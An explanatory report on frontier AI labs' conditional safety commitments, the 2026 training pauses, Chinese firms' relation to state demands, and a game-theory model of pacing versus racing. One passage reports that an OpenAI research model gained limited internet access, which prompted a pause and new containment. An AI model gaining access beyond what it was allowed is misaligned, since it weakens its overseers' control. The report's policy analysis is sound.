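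Chinese companies make a similar argument about self-reliance. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) reports that after the chip controls and ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthroughs were not happening in China. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person company that installs DeepSeek for the military, advertises its "domestically produced core components". There is less evidence of direct lobbying than in the United States, partly because Chinese companies seldom publish what they ask of their government.

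### Whether a Chinese company can refuse

Chinese law gives a company little basis for refusing state demands. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and companies must hand over data when the government requests it. The US government can also compel companies, such as under the Defense Production Act. But Anthropic could take its government to court and win part of its case. A Chinese developer could hardly expect the same, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

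Known cases are less clear than the law. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after regulators suggested that it wait. Within days they opened an investigation and removed its app from Chinese app stores, and they later fined it about $1.2 billion. DeepSeek also went against official advice when it returned to Nvidia chips for training, but no punishment is publicly known, and state-backed investors bought into it the following year. The most likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek had tried to comply, failed for technical reasons, and continued to support the goal of using Chinese chips.

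Neither company refused its military anything, and no Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have done so. That doesn't prove that none could, because a refusal would probably not be made public. Developers that publish their weights may also never be asked. In February 2026, the military banned 100 Trust from its contracts for a year for falsifying bid documents, not for declining work.

The rest is inference. By the simple calculation used earlier for Palantir and Microsoft, a company gains from refusing only if complying would lose it more revenue than the government can take away. A Chinese regulator can threaten nearly all of a developer's consumer business at home by withdrawing its permission to serve the public. The possible loss of foreign customers does little to offset that threat. Airbnb and DoorDash, which have both used Chinese models, told the House committees that they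 had never paid a Chinese developer, so losing users like them would not reduce a developer's revenue. A Chinese company can therefore probably delay, bargain over how to comply and cite technical difficulties, but openly refusing a direct demand on national security would be very risky.

American policy gives DeepSeek little reason to risk turning down military requests. The order against the company cites the possibility of Chinese authorities accessing American data on its servers. DeepSeek could turn down every military request and still face the same exclusion, because that possibility would remain.

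## Pauses and safety promises that depend on rivals

Like DeepSeek, an American lab may achieve little by slowing its own development unless its rivals slow down too. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by making some of their safety promises depend on what other developers do. These conditional commitments hold only while rivals show comparable restraint.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

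OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, explains how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. When OpenAI announced the revision, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

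Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI has a reasonable case for it, since strict safeguards may protect nobody if dangerous users can switch to a careless competitor. But the same reasoning makes the condition about overall risk easy to meet, because a second dangerous model adds less to the total once one is already on the market.

The condition that a lab stay more protective than its rival also ties the standard to the least careful developer. Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and all have a clause like OpenAI's. If one releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40, the second may lower its safeguards to 41 and the third to 42. All three could then be far below the common standard, even though only the first lab broke with it.

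### What Anthropic changed in its promise to halt

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, defined sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic replaced its earlier policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth threatened the company over its red lines. Neither the new policy nor the announcement mentions that dispute. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

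Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Its working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
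| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the others, and Anthropic gives it as the reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

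Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished only after more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

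The last of these reasons would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. If nobody can meet a standard, a company that has promised to halt until it meets that standard may have to halt for years. Anthropic rewrote its promise before that could happen, so Turner's objection to Google's revision applies here too: a company should not talk itself out of an earlier commitment.

Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the old promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, and it explained why. It also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make it harder to lower safety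 standards quietly, but they don't require a halt.

Anthropic says the old policy also led it to build better filters against weapons misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic describes the burden of those safeguards as reasonable, so this is better evidence that rivals will copy undemanding precautions than that they would copy a halt.

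### How a conditional promise holds or unravels

Suppose two labs each promise to hold back for as long as the other does. If both start out holding back, neither gains much by racing, because the other will soon race too. But if both start out racing, they can continue without breaking their promises. The promises are therefore compatible with either restraint or racing, as in a stag hunt.

Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence about all of them, so a single secretive lab could release Anthropic from this promise, even if that lab was careful. If there were four competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that its models are safe, the chance that all four could do so would be 0.8⁴, or 41%.

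OpenAI's clause has the opposite default, keeping its requirements in place until a rival releases something dangerous. If OpenAI is unsure what rivals have done, the requirements stay. But a single dangerous release is enough to let OpenAI lower them. Anthropic's policy also has a better way to restore stricter requirements, because it would oblige Anthropic to match careful competitors. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still included the appendix on competitors.

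In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" that doesn't need safety promises that depend on rivals. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. If he is right, a lab that holds back alone recovers some of its losses by attracting talent. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The effect is also limited to practices that researchers know about.

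### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. But within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their own work.

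OpenAI announced the first pause, a two-week stop to some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

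A lab has a selfish reason to stop after an incident of this kind, since another could damage its own systems or reputation. The September pause lasted 11 days, too short for most competitors to overtake OpenAI. The pause is good evidence that a lab can halt its largest projects at short notice, but weak evidence that it would do so for months.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on model capabilities to safety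 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Under the second commitment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The ranges around these medians are very wide.

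| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The first estimate is small because it assumes the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The delayed AI model can then start from better methods, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model behind these estimates slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes the wait applies throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, which is more than Anthropic has promised. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement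 to an AI model.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). They explain that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can be substantial commercially even if the safety benefit is only a few days, because a late product can lose a lab customers, while the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends on all its research and on its rivals'. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog beside the Grand Canyon. He later revised the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei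 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Still, Anthropic did more than its policy required. The policy would have obliged it to delay if it had a clear lead, but with rivals only months behind, it could hardly claim one.

### When two firms can keep to a slower pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, stopping was permanent and ended the danger. In the new model, two firms can adjust their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and whatever they have already built stays dangerous during a pause.

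A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate λ. The paper lets λ grow with the distance above the threshold, but this explanation keeps it constant for simplicity.

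A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both gain if they advance together.

"Pacing" means that both firms move along the safety threshold at speed g. If both race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below this amount, the extra growth is worth the risk and the firms cannot sustain pacing. A leader that slows to g while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because only its own progress slows. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing while it is ahead, even if its rival never slows. When λ is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

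With α = 2 and β = 1, values the paper uses in its examples, the limits are as follows.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| 0.9 | λ below 0.1 | λ from 0.1 to 0.2 | λ above 0.2 |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less speed. The model treats the rate of safety research, g, as fixed, but if labs can raise it by moving staff to safety work, doing so also makes restraint more attractive to their competitors.

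In one of the paper's examples, with g = 0.5 and an average risk equivalent to λ = 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, in discounted profits per unit of its initial profit rate. Slowing until its rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and, according to the paper's formulas, 0.370 if the rival slows too. Slowing first therefore lowers the leader's discounted profits by about 1.5% if the rival keeps racing and raises them by about 7% if it slows. On these numbers, the leader should slow if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will do the same.

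The firms can also sustain pacing with a threat, the harshest form of conditional commitment. Both pace until either one races, and then both race forever. This works in the model because each firm sees exactly what the other does. If real labs adopted this strategy, one of them could mistakenly conclude that the other was racing, which could end the restraint permanently.

### Why hidden progress makes cheating attractive

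Labs often use AI models internally before releasing them. In a further version of the theoretical model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag L, when the rival deploys what it has built. A firm that cheats can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival then starts racing too, but it can never catch up because both firms have the same top speed. The cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

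The table uses the paper's formula to calculate the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained. It assumes a constant risk, g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3. The last column compares this lag with the average time before a race would end in disaster.

| Risk (λ) | Longest lag | Share of average time to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 14% |
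| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

At moderate risk, even a short period of secrecy can break an agreement that both firms prefer. With any such period, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. A firm that slows down alone cannot make the world safer if its rival keeps building more advanced AI.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Such access may do more to help labs restrain one another than a six-week delay, provided competitors believe the evaluators and let them in too.

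Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Holding a model back may prevent harm, but it also widens the gap between what a lab has and what its rivals can see. Evaluators who could report on unreleased models would narrow that gap.

The model also treats a hidden system as harmless until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's September pause followed trouble with a research model, so real labs can face risks before release. Those earlier risks might deter some cheating, because a lab that raced in secret would be in danger sooner, but the lab would also expose its rivals to a risk they couldn't see.

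### Restraint that needs governments

Lab leaders Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's September proposal on pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. In February, OpenAI reportedly thought antitrust law prevented it from discussing Pentagon terms with Anthropic. Critics of government intervention warn that common limits could protect the largest firms from new competitors.

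The labs would also have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not train models below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but prefer other methods, partly because labs could game the measure. Pachocki notes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements made after pretraining.

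Competition from China limits how much time American labs could gain by agreeing among themselves. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, a one- to two-year slowdown in the United States alone would use up that lead, unless export controls widened it or China slowed down too.

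Amodei proposes coordination with China but considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The two disagree mainly about how long it would take to make very advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it would take many years, longer than any US lead would last.

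Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both labs at the same time, in early December 2026, to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which the labs say pose no immediate threat to the public.

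A joint request can ease the labs' dilemma, since neither has to fear losing ground to the other. But the NSA is hardly neutral. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from learning of a weakness before anyone else. It also belongs to the department that had excluded Anthropic as a security risk.

The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

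The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research at all. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. This is a strong objection, because defenders need the research to replace weak codes. If a foreign lab found the same weaknesses during a pause, it could use them while American defenders were still unprepared. Restricting the details of an attack while continuing to work on defences avoids most of that risk, and the labs' statement is closer to that approach than to what the NSA reportedly wanted.

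The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers more countries but commits them to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

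The alerts could be useful, since labs that know more about one another's problems have less reason to assume the worst. However, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two governments with the most influence over frontier AI have therefore accepted no duties under the Call, and OpenAI and Anthropic still compete with a frontier lab that has made none of the Call's promises. The Call also cannot trigger Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, because that promise requires strong evidence about every rival with a highly capable model, including Google if it has one.
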